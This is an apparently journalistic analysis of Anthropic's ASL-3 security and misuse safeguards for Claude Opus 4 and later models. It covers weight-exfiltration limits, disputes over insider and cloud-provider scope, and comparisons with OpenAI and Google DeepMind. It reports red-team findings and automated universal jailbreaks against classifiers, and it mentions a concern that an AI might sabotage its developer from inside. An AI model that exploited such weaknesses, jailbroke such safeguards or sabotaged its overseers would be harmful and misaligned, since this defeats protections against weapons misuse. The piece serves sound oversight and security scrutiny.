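Outside partners checked the list for gaps, and red-teamers simulated attacks to find weaknesses Anthropic had overlooked. The company then added more than 100 new controls to its existing ASL-2 controls, and described four of the new ones in some detail.

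**Two-party control.** An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access then expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one employee's account would usually have to deceive or compromise a colleague as well.

Company devices run only programs on an approved list. Anthropic claimed that this measure and its detection software together block "less sophisticated malware". The claim does not cover how the devices would fare against a well-built attack.

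In the code repositories that hold model weights and security systems, programmers have to sign every change with a cryptographic key so that others can verify who made it. Named teams are responsible for the critical parts of the code there, and some changes need extra reviewers. These rules make it harder for an attacker to insert a back door into software that handles the weights. Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes, mostly in less sensitive files.

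Anthropic limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. It called this limit experimental and considered it more unusual than its other security measures, which many security-conscious companies use.

The limits take advantage of the size of the weights. If the file holds S bits and the connection lets out at most B bits per second, copying it takes at least S/B seconds. Anthropic published neither its limit nor the size of Claude Opus 4, but an imaginary file of one terabyte shows the effect:

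| Limit on outgoing data | Shortest time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |

With the highest limit, a thief could finish before anyone had read the first alert, while the lowest would give security staff more than a week to notice the transfer and stop it. The limit only slows a theft, so it depends on monitoring that detects the transfer. A thief could also shorten the delay by compressing the weights, and the limit would not stop someone who stole the hardware.

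The limits were in place on 22 May, but Anthropic called them "preliminary". It expected to make it very difficult for an attacker who had already broken into its systems to take the weights unnoticed, but only "over time". By its own description, the limits were not yet tight enough for their main purpose. The work had already helped Anthropic understand how data was leaving its systems. It thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as a step towards that.

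### The shortcomings Anthropic acknowledged

Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. An exception exempts a person or system from a rule, for example because following it would stop a researcher's work. Large organisations nearly always have some exceptions, and admitting to them is more informative than claiming to have none. But Anthropic did not say how many there were or whether any affected the weights. It also planned to better track how quickly it closed them, which suggests that it did not yet have a clear view of this.

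The share of staff working on security was also near the lower end of what Anthropic had expected. The ASL-3 Security Standard calls for roughly 5 to 10 per cent, and the company reported 5.2 per cent in security and "security-adjacent" roles. The share had apparently been higher a year earlier. A comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an October 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quoted Anthropic's May 2024 figure of around 8 per cent and its expectation that the share would grow. The two counts may not have used the same definition. A company that is hiring quickly can also add security staff while their share falls, so the drop does not prove that Anthropic was putting less effort into security.

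Outside auditors had examined Anthropic's "initial ASL-3 design of controls" and made what the company called important suggestions for improving it. A design audit assesses whether the planned controls would be adequate if they worked. To check whether controls do work, auditors usually sample them in operation. Anthropic expected to have that kind of audit too, but its policy requires only that it develop plans for one. It could therefore meet the audit criterion on release day without an outside test of the finished controls, and it reported no such test.

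Anthropic also held several general security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, some of which required audits. They are evidence of a well-run security programme, but they were not designed to establish whether a criminal gang could steal a model's weights, so they do not fill the gap.

### The change of 14 May 2025

Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed which of its own employees the ASL-3 Security Standard must protect against. Since October 2024, Anthropic had promised "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It kept the same sentence in the version of 31 March 2025.

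In the new wording, Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic insider risk" but excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from this promise. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because it refers to insiders' access to the systems that process model weights, not their skill.

| Who tries to steal the weights | Until 14 May | From 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| An employee with no access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
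| An employee who has such access, or can request it, and acts alone | Covered, as part of "most insider risk" | Not covered |
| An employee working for a foreign state | Covered, unless highly sophisticated | Not covered |
| A criminal gang using the hacked account of an employee with access | Covered | Unclear: the gang is in scope, but employees with this access are not |

Anthropic gave its reasons for the change in the policy's change log. For CBRN weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It reasoned that relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they did not add much to the risk. ASL-3 security also applies to models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic was mainly concerned that the AI might sabotage the company from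 inside, which does not depend on theft. On its website, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision".

The argument about CBRN weapons is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights, but weaker if the thief sells or publishes them. One theft could then give as many people access to the model's dangerous capabilities as a jailbreak could, and no fix would stop them.

The change in wording did not necessarily make the weights less secure. Anthropic kept two-party control, which restrains the employees whom the new wording leaves out, since only they can get access. But if one of them stole the weights, the theft would no longer mean that Anthropic had failed to meet its standard.

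### Whether Anthropic had met the earlier wording

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change the day after the release, objecting to the weaker protection and to what the timing implied.

Anthropic had not explained what it meant by systems that process model weights. He thought that if the phrase covered everyone who could work with a model other than through a tightly restricted interface, the excluded group might include a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that the company could be well protected against organised cybercrime without protecting against these employees, because hackers typically break in by taking over an insider's account. The exclusion also makes it harder for employees who know about security to tell whether the company meets the standard, because their easiest test is to ask how they would steal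 the weights themselves.

Anthropic's policy requires ASL-3 security, or equivalent temporary measures, as soon as the company cannot rule out that a model needs them. Greenblatt suspected that when Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4, its protections met the new wording but not the old, since he saw no other obvious reason for the change. If so, Anthropic would have been in breach of its policy until 14 May.

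He allowed for three ways in which the company could have complied throughout:

- Anthropic may have met the old wording with temporary measures that were too costly to keep, such as deleting every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the new wording took effect.
- A late security assessment may have found a weakness, and Anthropic may have covered it with temporary measures until it changed the text. Greenblatt thought it would be bad for compliance to depend on an assessment made at the last minute.
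- Anthropic may not have decided that it needed ASL-3 until after 14 May. This would mean that it made the decision within eight days of the release. He thought it would be especially bad if the company had delayed its tests until the standard was lower.

Anthropic may also have removed a promise it had not broken, because its staff considered the promise pointless for this threat. They had reason to compare their controls with the text that spring, since Anthropic had decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to put ASL-3 protections on its next model. But the same comparison could have revealed a real shortfall.

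Internal Anthropic records could show whether its security safeguards were ready when required. The most useful would be the record of when Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. If that was after 14 May, the old wording never applied to the model. If it was earlier, the next record to look for is a plan for temporary measures, which Anthropic requires its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer to share with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The auditors' comments on insiders, and the number of employees whom the new wording excludes, would show how far Anthropic was from meeting the old standard.

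Anthropic also promised that, about once a year, it would commission an outside review of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. That review could cover dates and approvals, but it does not cover whether the safeguards were good enough.

Greenblatt did not think the immediate danger was great. He was somewhat sympathetic to the view that security matters less for CBRN risks at this level, and he wrote that other companies had made worse security commitments. He objected mainly that outsiders had to trust Anthropic on whether it had complied. That objection applies whichever explanation is right. Anthropic's launch report compares its controls only with wording that was then eight days old, so there is no published evidence that Claude Opus 4 would have met the standard as it stood when the company issued its February warning.

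### The dispute over cloud providers

The definition of an insider came up again in November 2025, when Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He was concerned about the companies that run Claude in their data centres. His argument has five steps:

1. Anthropic has promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are corporations, so the promise covers any such teams they have.
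2. Claude is available in many of these companies' cloud regions, so copies of the weights must be in many of their data centres. These are probably ordinary data centres, without the extra precautions of high-security government clouds.
3. If a senior executive approved, an espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. Anthropic probably has no cameras there, and even if it had, it could not easily check that its host was telling the truth.
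4. It is extremely difficult to stop someone with unlimited physical access from reading a machine's memory. Anthropic had itself published a paper on how to make this harder, and most of the measures in it were not standard practice in data centres.
5. Anthropic is therefore not highly protected against these teams, and is in breach of its policy.

Habryka considered two exemptions that might excuse Anthropic. One covers insiders, which he took to mean people who work for the company. The other covers roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to build novel attacks. He argued that a host would not need a novel attack to read its own machines, and that if the list included Amazon and Google, it would be hard to keep to ten.

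He added that Microsoft's data centres had a reputation for weaker security, so a wider range of attackers might now be able to reach the weights, though he was not confident of this. Because Microsoft had only just begun to offer Claude, the argument about the May release concerns Amazon and Google.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections wherever it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He could not discuss specific partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that the 14 May change, which had excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

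Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, took the same view of the 14 May change and said the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that these companies had teams dedicated to stealing from partners, or that executives would agree to such theft while AI had roughly its present abilities. At this level he was worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought security that kept out most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat.

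The two men then disagreed about who counts as an insider. Karnofsky thought a definition by the American government's cybersecurity agency supported defining insiders by authorised access rather than employment. He considered this a natural category, because people with authorised access are hard to guard against for similar reasons wherever they work. Habryka replied that he had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and that none had read the policy this way. He argued that if the chief executives of rival companies could be insiders, Anthropic could send them its weights unencrypted without breaking its policy.

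They also disagreed about how many people the policy exempted. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas Habryka and others had understood the number to be 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the policy refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, which is much broader. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the policy was worded that way.

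This exchange shows the main problem with Anthropic's defence, which needs a broad reading of the exemption to put Habryka's scenario out of scope and a narrow one to keep the exempt group small. The broad reading exempts cloud executives because they can reach the machines, but it also exempts a great many other people. The narrow reading does not exempt most of the people in Habryka's scenario, because they have no authorised access to the weights. They would then count as a corporate espionage team, which the standard covers.

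The policy's wording mostly supports Habryka. The footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and the policy has a separate criterion for partners' environments. Anthropic had also reported in May that it required its partners to have equivalent controls, including penetration testing, approval for access and "insider threat protections". That requirement would be a real obstacle to a rogue engineer at a cloud company, but a much smaller one to an executive who could overrule the people enforcing it.

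Karnofsky has the stronger argument about the size of the danger. Even Habryka estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth the risk within a year. He did not consider Anthropic's choice very reckless, and mainly wanted to know whether the policy constrained the company at all. A cloud provider that stole Claude would also be unlikely to supply terrorists with weapons advice, the threat ASL-3 was activated to address.

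Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer and aims to clarify the point in the next update. The company therefore decides what the ambiguous words mean, so a critic cannot use them to show a breach. Karnofsky said that he would push for a clearer text.

### What Anthropic had promised in 2023

The 2023 version of the policy required protection against a wider range of attackers. It committed Anthropic to making theft unlikely by non-state attackers, except for about ten with state-level resources, and to preventing states from stealing the weights "without significant expense". In October 2024 Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude state programmes that specifically target the company. This removed a protection that the original policy had treated as part of ASL-3, though the change was not a last-minute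 adjustment, since it came four months before the company's warning about its next model.

The 2023 policy also set out security "themes" for ASL-3, based on a forthcoming RAND report about protecting model weights. Anthropic promised to publish a fuller list of the ASL-3 measures it had implemented once the RAND report was out. RAND published the report in May 2024. In October, a commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted that "this list never appeared".

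Anthropic did publish two related documents, the non-binding plan of October 2024 and the incomplete overview that accompanied Claude Opus 4. Comparing the two with the 2023 themes gives a mixed picture:

| Theme in the 2023 policy | What Anthropic published later |
|---|---|
| Devices that run only allowed software | Planned in 2024, in place in 2025 |
| Approval by more than one person | Planned in 2024, in place in 2025 |
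| Secure software builds with cryptographic signatures | Planned in 2024, in place in 2025 |
| Access to weights through managed tools instead of direct downloads | Planned in 2024, not described in 2025 |
| A dedicated red team, with continuing access to designs and code, to test for insider threats | Simulated insider attacks planned in 2024; red-team exercises reported in 2025, with no mention of insiders |
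| A cap on the number of queries for each set of credentials | In neither document |
| No equivalent | Limits on outgoing data, in place in 2025 |

The 2025 overview fulfilled much of the promise about a year after the RAND report appeared. By then, Anthropic had replaced the promise in the policy with a commitment to publish summaries of its safeguards assessments.

Commenters on the same post disagreed about whether the rewritten security standard was weaker. One called it vaguer because Anthropic had dropped many specific measures. Another replied that it was more specific about what mattered most, namely which attackers the company had to stop and how it would check its threat model. The first commenter came to agree, reasoning that nobody knew in advance which measures would work best, so a company that committed to particular ones would waste effort. But he added that strong versions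 of a general commitment need outside auditing.

An Anthropic employee replied in that discussion that he knew of no third party able to do such an audit. A METR employee disagreed, writing that developers' unwillingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than a shortage of qualified evaluators. They were talking mainly about tests of dangerous capabilities. The Anthropic employee's objection is weaker for security, because many firms audit security controls and Anthropic had already hired some to review its design.

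### OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed much less about how it protected its weights than about its monitors. It listed a few measures in its June 2025 post on biology, and when it released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, it claimed that its security controls met the requirement for High models. Unlike Anthropic, it did not publish the number of its controls, the share of its staff working on security, or the remaining exceptions.

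OpenAI's framework calls for regular third-party audits of these controls, but the company did not name an auditor or publish a finding with either release. The outside testers it named, including the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Gray Swan, tried to break its safeguards against misuse. Some found serious weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed. The company published no comparable evidence for weight security, so readers cannot tell whether an outside team tried to steal the weights, or how far it got.

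The framework also makes it difficult to argue that OpenAI fell short. Because Anthropic had listed the attackers it meant to stop, Greenblatt and Habryka could accuse it of missing its standard. OpenAI published no such list, so critics cannot show that it was supposed to be protected against a particular cloud provider or employee. The analyst who complained in July that a claim to meet the High standard would be almost impossible to disprove was right, given how the framework is worded. The lack of a dispute like the one over Anthropic's cloud hosts therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was better protected. In May, before OpenAI had designated any product High, Greenblatt judged that o3 was about as likely as Claude Opus 4 to need ASL-3 protections but was much less well protected.

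### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind claimed RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. A level defined by another organisation is easier to check than wording the developer chose itself, but Google DeepMind did not publish the controls behind its claim or name an outside assessor who had confirmed it.

SL2 is also a fairly low level for the threat at issue. A commenter on Habryka's post quoted the RAND report as making insider threats, such as company employees, a key concern at SL3, one level higher. After the change of 14 May, Anthropic's standard still covered employees without access to the weights. This comparison is rough because the two standards do not match exactly. Google also runs its own data centres, so unlike Anthropic it does not have to trust a rival company with its weights.

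Google DeepMind said that it already met SL2, so the alert for Deep Think did not require it to strengthen its protection of the weights. The new measures it announced with the model were all misuse mitigations.

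## How the misuse safeguards held up after release

After release, attackers had months to probe the versions that customers used. Their findings help show whether the safeguards were adequate at launch and whether the developers then improved them fast enough, but the date of a finding does not show which of these it concerns. A weakness that testers report in December could have existed since the launch in May, or it could depend on an attack devised after the launch.

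### How long experts needed

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarizes its tests of several companies' systems. The testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they attacked, but some systems had become much harder to break. The institute illustrated this improvement with two leading models released six months apart.

On the older model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness, and the jailbreak worked on 98 per cent of harmful biological requests. On the newer model, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to devise a new jailbreak, which worked 89 per cent of the time. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

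The institute did not name the two models, so the result cannot be attributed to Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent. It did link the general improvement to the kinds of safeguards those launches relied on, including Constitutional Classifiers. Seven hours is still much less than the at least 33 hours that Anthropic estimated for the winners of its public challenge. The institute's testers are specialists, and at least OpenAI had given them access that real attackers lack, which may explain part of the gap.

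The institute also disagreed with Anthropic about how much jailbreaks degrade a model's answers. Anthropic had relied on the idea that most jailbreaks make the answers much worse. The institute wrote that its universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Both claims can be true, since Anthropic was describing most jailbreaks and the institute was describing those its experts had worked on hardest. If so, the loss of quality protects best against careless attackers and least against skilled ones who keep searching or beginners who obtain their methods.

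Safeguards improved unevenly. On one model, experts needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests and 10 minutes for another kind of request. For the same kind of request, the time needed differed more than tenfold between two recent models from different companies. The institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, attributed the gains to investment in engineering. If he is right, developers largely chose how strong their safeguards were at release.

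In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a fully automated method for developing universal jailbreaks. The institute believed this was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, and the first to beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from human-written attacks. OpenAI had designated GPT-5's reasoning model High. Earlier estimates measured the difficulty of jailbreaking in hours of skilled human work. Automation makes those hours a poorer guide to difficulty, and makes it more important for developers to detect attackers' accounts.

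The time needed to find a jailbreak did not clearly increase in 2026. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. It got one working on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks. CNAS did not say what the requests were about in either case, so these results may not concern biology.

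### What was wrong with the first classifiers

Anthropic's own researchers identified the main fault. The first-generation classifier that judged answers did not see the prompts, and Cunningham and colleagues found that some harmful exchanges looked harmless when each half was read alone. Claude Opus 4 launched with this design on 22 May 2025, so the fault was probably present at release, regardless of when the researchers found it.

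They replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads the prompt together with the answer as the model writes it, then asked red-teamers to attack the new system. As before, they counted a weakness as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of the eight CBRN questions.

| Classifier system | Model it guarded | Red-team queries | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per 100,000 queries |
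|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap first check, stronger second check | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

Reading the whole exchange appears to halve the rate of serious weaknesses, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally strong and every query had the same chance of success, a gap at least this wide in the new system's favour would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The time needed for a jailbreak also favours the new system. Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions took 27 hours on average on the old system. Red-teamers found only one such jailbreak on the new system, and it took 100 hours.

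The new classifier needed about 50 per cent more computing power than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues tried a third system, in which a small model checks all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a stronger one. This cut the computing power needed by a factor of 5.4, partly because of more efficient software and newer models. No participant in the bounty on the third system found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence of security than it seems, because it may not attract the people best able to find one.

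The final version replaces the small model with a probe, a classifier that reads the main model's internal activity and needs very little compute. It flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, compared with the 0.38 per cent of extra refusals in the first study. More than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no attack that drew answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. "Comparable" is less precise than the old test of half an unguarded model's detail, so the two tests may not be exactly equivalent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company had tested.

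The paper appeared in January 2026, about eight months after Claude Opus 4 was released. Its traffic figure came from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score real conversations without acting on them, so it does not show when customers first had the new protection. Anthropic had warned at launch that flaws in the underlying design might take weeks or months to fix. A redesign that took eight months would be at the far end of that range, but Anthropic also changed the live classifiers repeatedly in the meantime.

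### The forecast and the speed of repair

Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it had not become aware of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. It had forecast that an effective one would be available on at most 10–20% of days, and on that evidence the forecast held comfortably for about nine months.

Bounty participants and outside red-teamers privately reported several jailbreaks to Anthropic, which said these "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It had fixed all but the most recent, which it was still working on, and promised to return to the subject in its next risk report. It did not say how many jailbreaks there were or how long each repair took, so readers cannot compare its record with its earlier statement that adjusting a classifier could often take one to ten days.

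Slow repairs matter to the forecast even though no jailbreak became public. Over nine months, a single leaked jailbreak that took two months to repair would have been available on about 22 per cent of days, above the top of Anthropic's range. The forecast came true because effective jailbreaks stayed private. Anthropic had also expected rapid repair to keep the figure low, but no public jailbreak tested that expectation, and repairs of the private ones were slower than it had expected.

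The bounty probably helped keep jailbreaks private. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and attack a special copy of the model, where Anthropic can watch their attempts and train its classifiers on them. The programme averaged more than 100 active hackers a month from May 2025. By February 2026 it paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, compared with $26,000 at launch. It tests eight biological questions, so it provides little information about the safeguards against chemical weapons.

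OpenAI's bounty is also confidential. This protects the public, but outsiders cannot use the bounty to judge how often OpenAI's safeguards failed or how fast the company fixed them.

By February 2026, Anthropic had also "de-emphasized" offline monitoring, one of the four layers it had planned in October 2024, because it had not found the results actionable enough. That left the bounty, outside red-teaming and firms that search public forums and black markets. Anthropic acknowledged that when those firms found no jailbreaks in private spaces, they may have failed to get into the right ones.

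Anthropic also tightened its exemptions from the classifiers over the same period. In November 2025 it began granting them to individual employees of large organisations instead of whole organisations. In February 2026 one life sciences company could still have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Anthropic also did not require classifiers on the models it offered to people with security clearances on American government networks. In May 2025 it had called abuse of an exemption "overall unlikely". In February 2026 it added "though not implausible", and it expected to grant more exemptions.

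### Eleven months without classifiers for contractors

The most serious lapse Anthropic disclosed was a gap in classifier coverage rather than a jailbreak. The company pays people through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers, which it uses in training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, drawing on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, reported that the biological classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from the first release under ASL-3 in May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

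A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer received the flagged conversations. The vast majority of these workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors screened them, but Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It thought that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

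After discovering the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that the workers had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises.
- 62 remained unexplained, and staff read all of them, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations chosen at random.

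The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations had possible dual uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is plausible, since Anthropic's threat model assumes a novice who needs help for weeks. But the conclusion depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous requests, because staff read fewer than 100 conversations from 133 million exchanges.

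At launch, Anthropic said such classifier downtime would be somewhat worse than a public jailbreak and expected it to be rare. For the contractors, the classifiers were off every day of the eleven months. This contradicts the expectation that downtime would be rare, but not the forecast about public jailbreaks, because the public never had this access.

The gap is also hard to reconcile with the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which governed these models until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The standard's criterion for trusted users required that anyone given a less protected version be under equivalent controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging. The contractors were using a less protected version with none of these controls working as they should. Anthropic never decided to give them that version, as it might point out, but in that case the standard failed because nobody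 had applied it.

Two of Anthropic's own checks missed the gap because the company had not counted the contractors' platforms as a place where risk could arise. In May 2025 it had promised to keep an inventory of its deployed models across different products and to assess whether each still had its safeguards. By February 2026 it was sending identical test prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that all three blocked the same content. Anthropic wrote that discovering the gap made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

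In August, Anthropic also changed its published February rating of the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons, from "very low but not negligible" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, called this a "quiet retroactive downgrade" and noted that no category in the new report rose above low.

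A second failure on the same platforms involved a much more capable model. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key, which they used for work they had not been assigned. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, without biological classifiers to block misuse. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but had not noticed it in the weeks before the tip.

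According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so Anthropic's record looks worse partly because it searched for the gap and disclosed it. Anthropic said it did this partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps.

### The launch and the months after it

The contractor gap was mostly a flaw in the safeguards as launched. It existed from the first day, and red-teaming could not have revealed it, because the red-teamers were attacking the classifiers and the fault lay in where Anthropic ran them. The two-part classifier design also dates from the launch. On the other hand, no universal jailbreak is known to have circulated publicly in the first nine months, although Anthropic had predicted at launch that the incentives to look for one would be somewhat limited, because the classifiers block only a small number of uses. Anthropic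 considered public jailbreaks the most important threat, so on the available evidence the launch safeguards did their main job for ordinary customers but did not cover a large group of other users.

The later record is harder to judge because progress was uneven. Anthropic made its classifiers stronger and much cheaper to run, which makes them easier to keep running across many products. It also raised its rewards and narrowed the exemptions. But it took longer than it wanted to fix known jailbreaks and cut most of its work on one method of detecting them. It also took eleven months to notice that a whole group of users had no classifiers, a gap that stronger classifiers could not make up for.

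The institute's automated attack beat GPT-5's input classifier about six months after the model's launch, so one layer of OpenAI's safeguards had a weakness that the company's 2025 tests had not ruled out. The attack does not show that an attacker would also have got past the other filters and avoided an account ban. Because the institute did not name the systems it compared, its comparisons cannot show whether Google improved the safeguards on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

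### Why the absence of known misuse is weak evidence

No public account links one of the designated models to a completed biological or chemical attack. Such attacks were very rare before these models existed, so a year without one would be likely even if the safeguards were poor. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a visible attack each year is 2 per cent with poor safeguards and 0.2 per cent with good ones. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would be only 50.5 per cent confident that the safeguards were good after a year without an attack.

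Anthropic's threat model assumes an attack would require a project lasting months, so misuse in the first weeks after a launch might not become visible until much later. Earlier signs, such as a conversation in which a model gave dangerous advice, can be found only if someone records and reviews them. For eleven months nobody reviewed the contractors' flagged conversations, and OpenAI doesn't keep the answers its models give to some API customers.

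The year may also have been quiet because the models could not have helped a novice much. The developers made these designations because they could not rule out a dangerous ability, and in February 2026 Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk that Claude Opus 4 and its successors posed. If the models could not have helped much, nothing would have happened even without classifiers, so the quiet year would not be evidence of how well the classifiers worked.

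Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse that the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO reported that Anthropic had blocked, among other things, research that could have led to biological weapons. These cases show that some people try to misuse the models and that Anthropic catches some of it. They do not show what share it catches, because the report does not include the attempts it missed. The cases also involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, some of which Anthropic ran without the ASL-3 classifiers, so a blocked project was not necessarily stopped by the classifiers.

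### The protections in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 under ASL-3. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 remained under ASL-2, without the strong classifiers. Anthropic's threshold covers both chemical and biological weapons, but the company still gave priority to biological weapons with pandemic potential. It thought chemical attacks would need many smaller operations to cause comparable harm and would give more warning.

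The classifiers were also aimed at known weapons. Anthropic has a separate threshold for help in creating new ones, and in February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold. The company had not extended the classifiers to every use that creating new weapons might involve, because blocking them all could hold back beneficial life sciences research and it was unsure whether the benefits of blocking would outweigh that harm.

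By August, that judgement depended on a revised threshold for new weapons. In May 2026, Anthropic had changed the threshold from AI that can "significantly help" relevant attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, saying the new wording tracked the threat more closely. In its August report, it wrote that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the revised threshold. According to a news item on the brokerage site Webull, the company rated the risks from both known and new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about new ones.

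The Associated Press reported in September that Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to its latest models against biological research that could also serve weapons work. The Next Web reported that the company had loosened the biology safeguards on one public model earlier in the year. Anthropic tuned Claude Fable 5's safeguards to be cautious, accepting that they would sometimes block harmless requests. That model became the first on which the American government imposed export controls, after researchers reported a jailbreak in June. The jailbreak concerned cyberattacks, and CNAS described its severity as contested. Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and withdraw access. When the government barred foreign nationals from using the model, the company cut off all public access.

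By mid-August, no outside body had checked Anthropic's full account of its biological safeguards. Since April 2026 the company's policy had allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a risk report, but the trust had not yet asked for one.

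## Accounts of release pressure and of the policies' effect

The developers' reports and system cards describe finished decisions. They rarely record whether a deadline shortened a test, or whether staff would have built a safeguard without a policy that required it. Among the few people who have discussed these questions publicly, most of those who saw the work on the safeguards were Anthropic employees, and most of the critics had to rely on published documents.

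### The policy as a deadline

Before any model reached ASL-3, Anthropic's staff expected the policy to push teams to finish safeguards by making releases depend on them. In 2024 Nick Joseph, then the company's head of training, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the policy put safety teams "under the same pressure as our product teams", because unfinished safeguards would delay revenue from any ASL-3 model Anthropic wanted to sell. He liked that the policy's requirements depended on whether the teams had succeeded, not how much they had spent.

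Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the same pressure as the first deadline approached. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a TIME article by Perrigo published on release day, quotes him from an interview earlier in May: "We really don't want to impact customers." Claude was then bringing in more than $2 billion a year. At the time of the interview, no more than three weeks before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was still finalising its safety measures.

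A deadline like this can push a company to finish its safeguards sooner, but it can also tempt the company to treat unfinished safeguards as finished.

Holden Karnofsky, who had defended Anthropic in the dispute over cloud providers, gave the fullest inside account on 24 February 2026, the day the company replaced its policy with version 3. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, and joined full time in January 2025. As an adviser to the Responsible Scaling Officer, he answered teams' questions about how to meet the ASL-3 commitments.

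He also had reasons to judge it kindly. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* notes that he has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, its president and co-founder. He led the writing of version 3 as well, so he had an interest in praising the parts of the old policy he kept and criticising those he dropped.

### Why he calls jailbreak robustness a partial success

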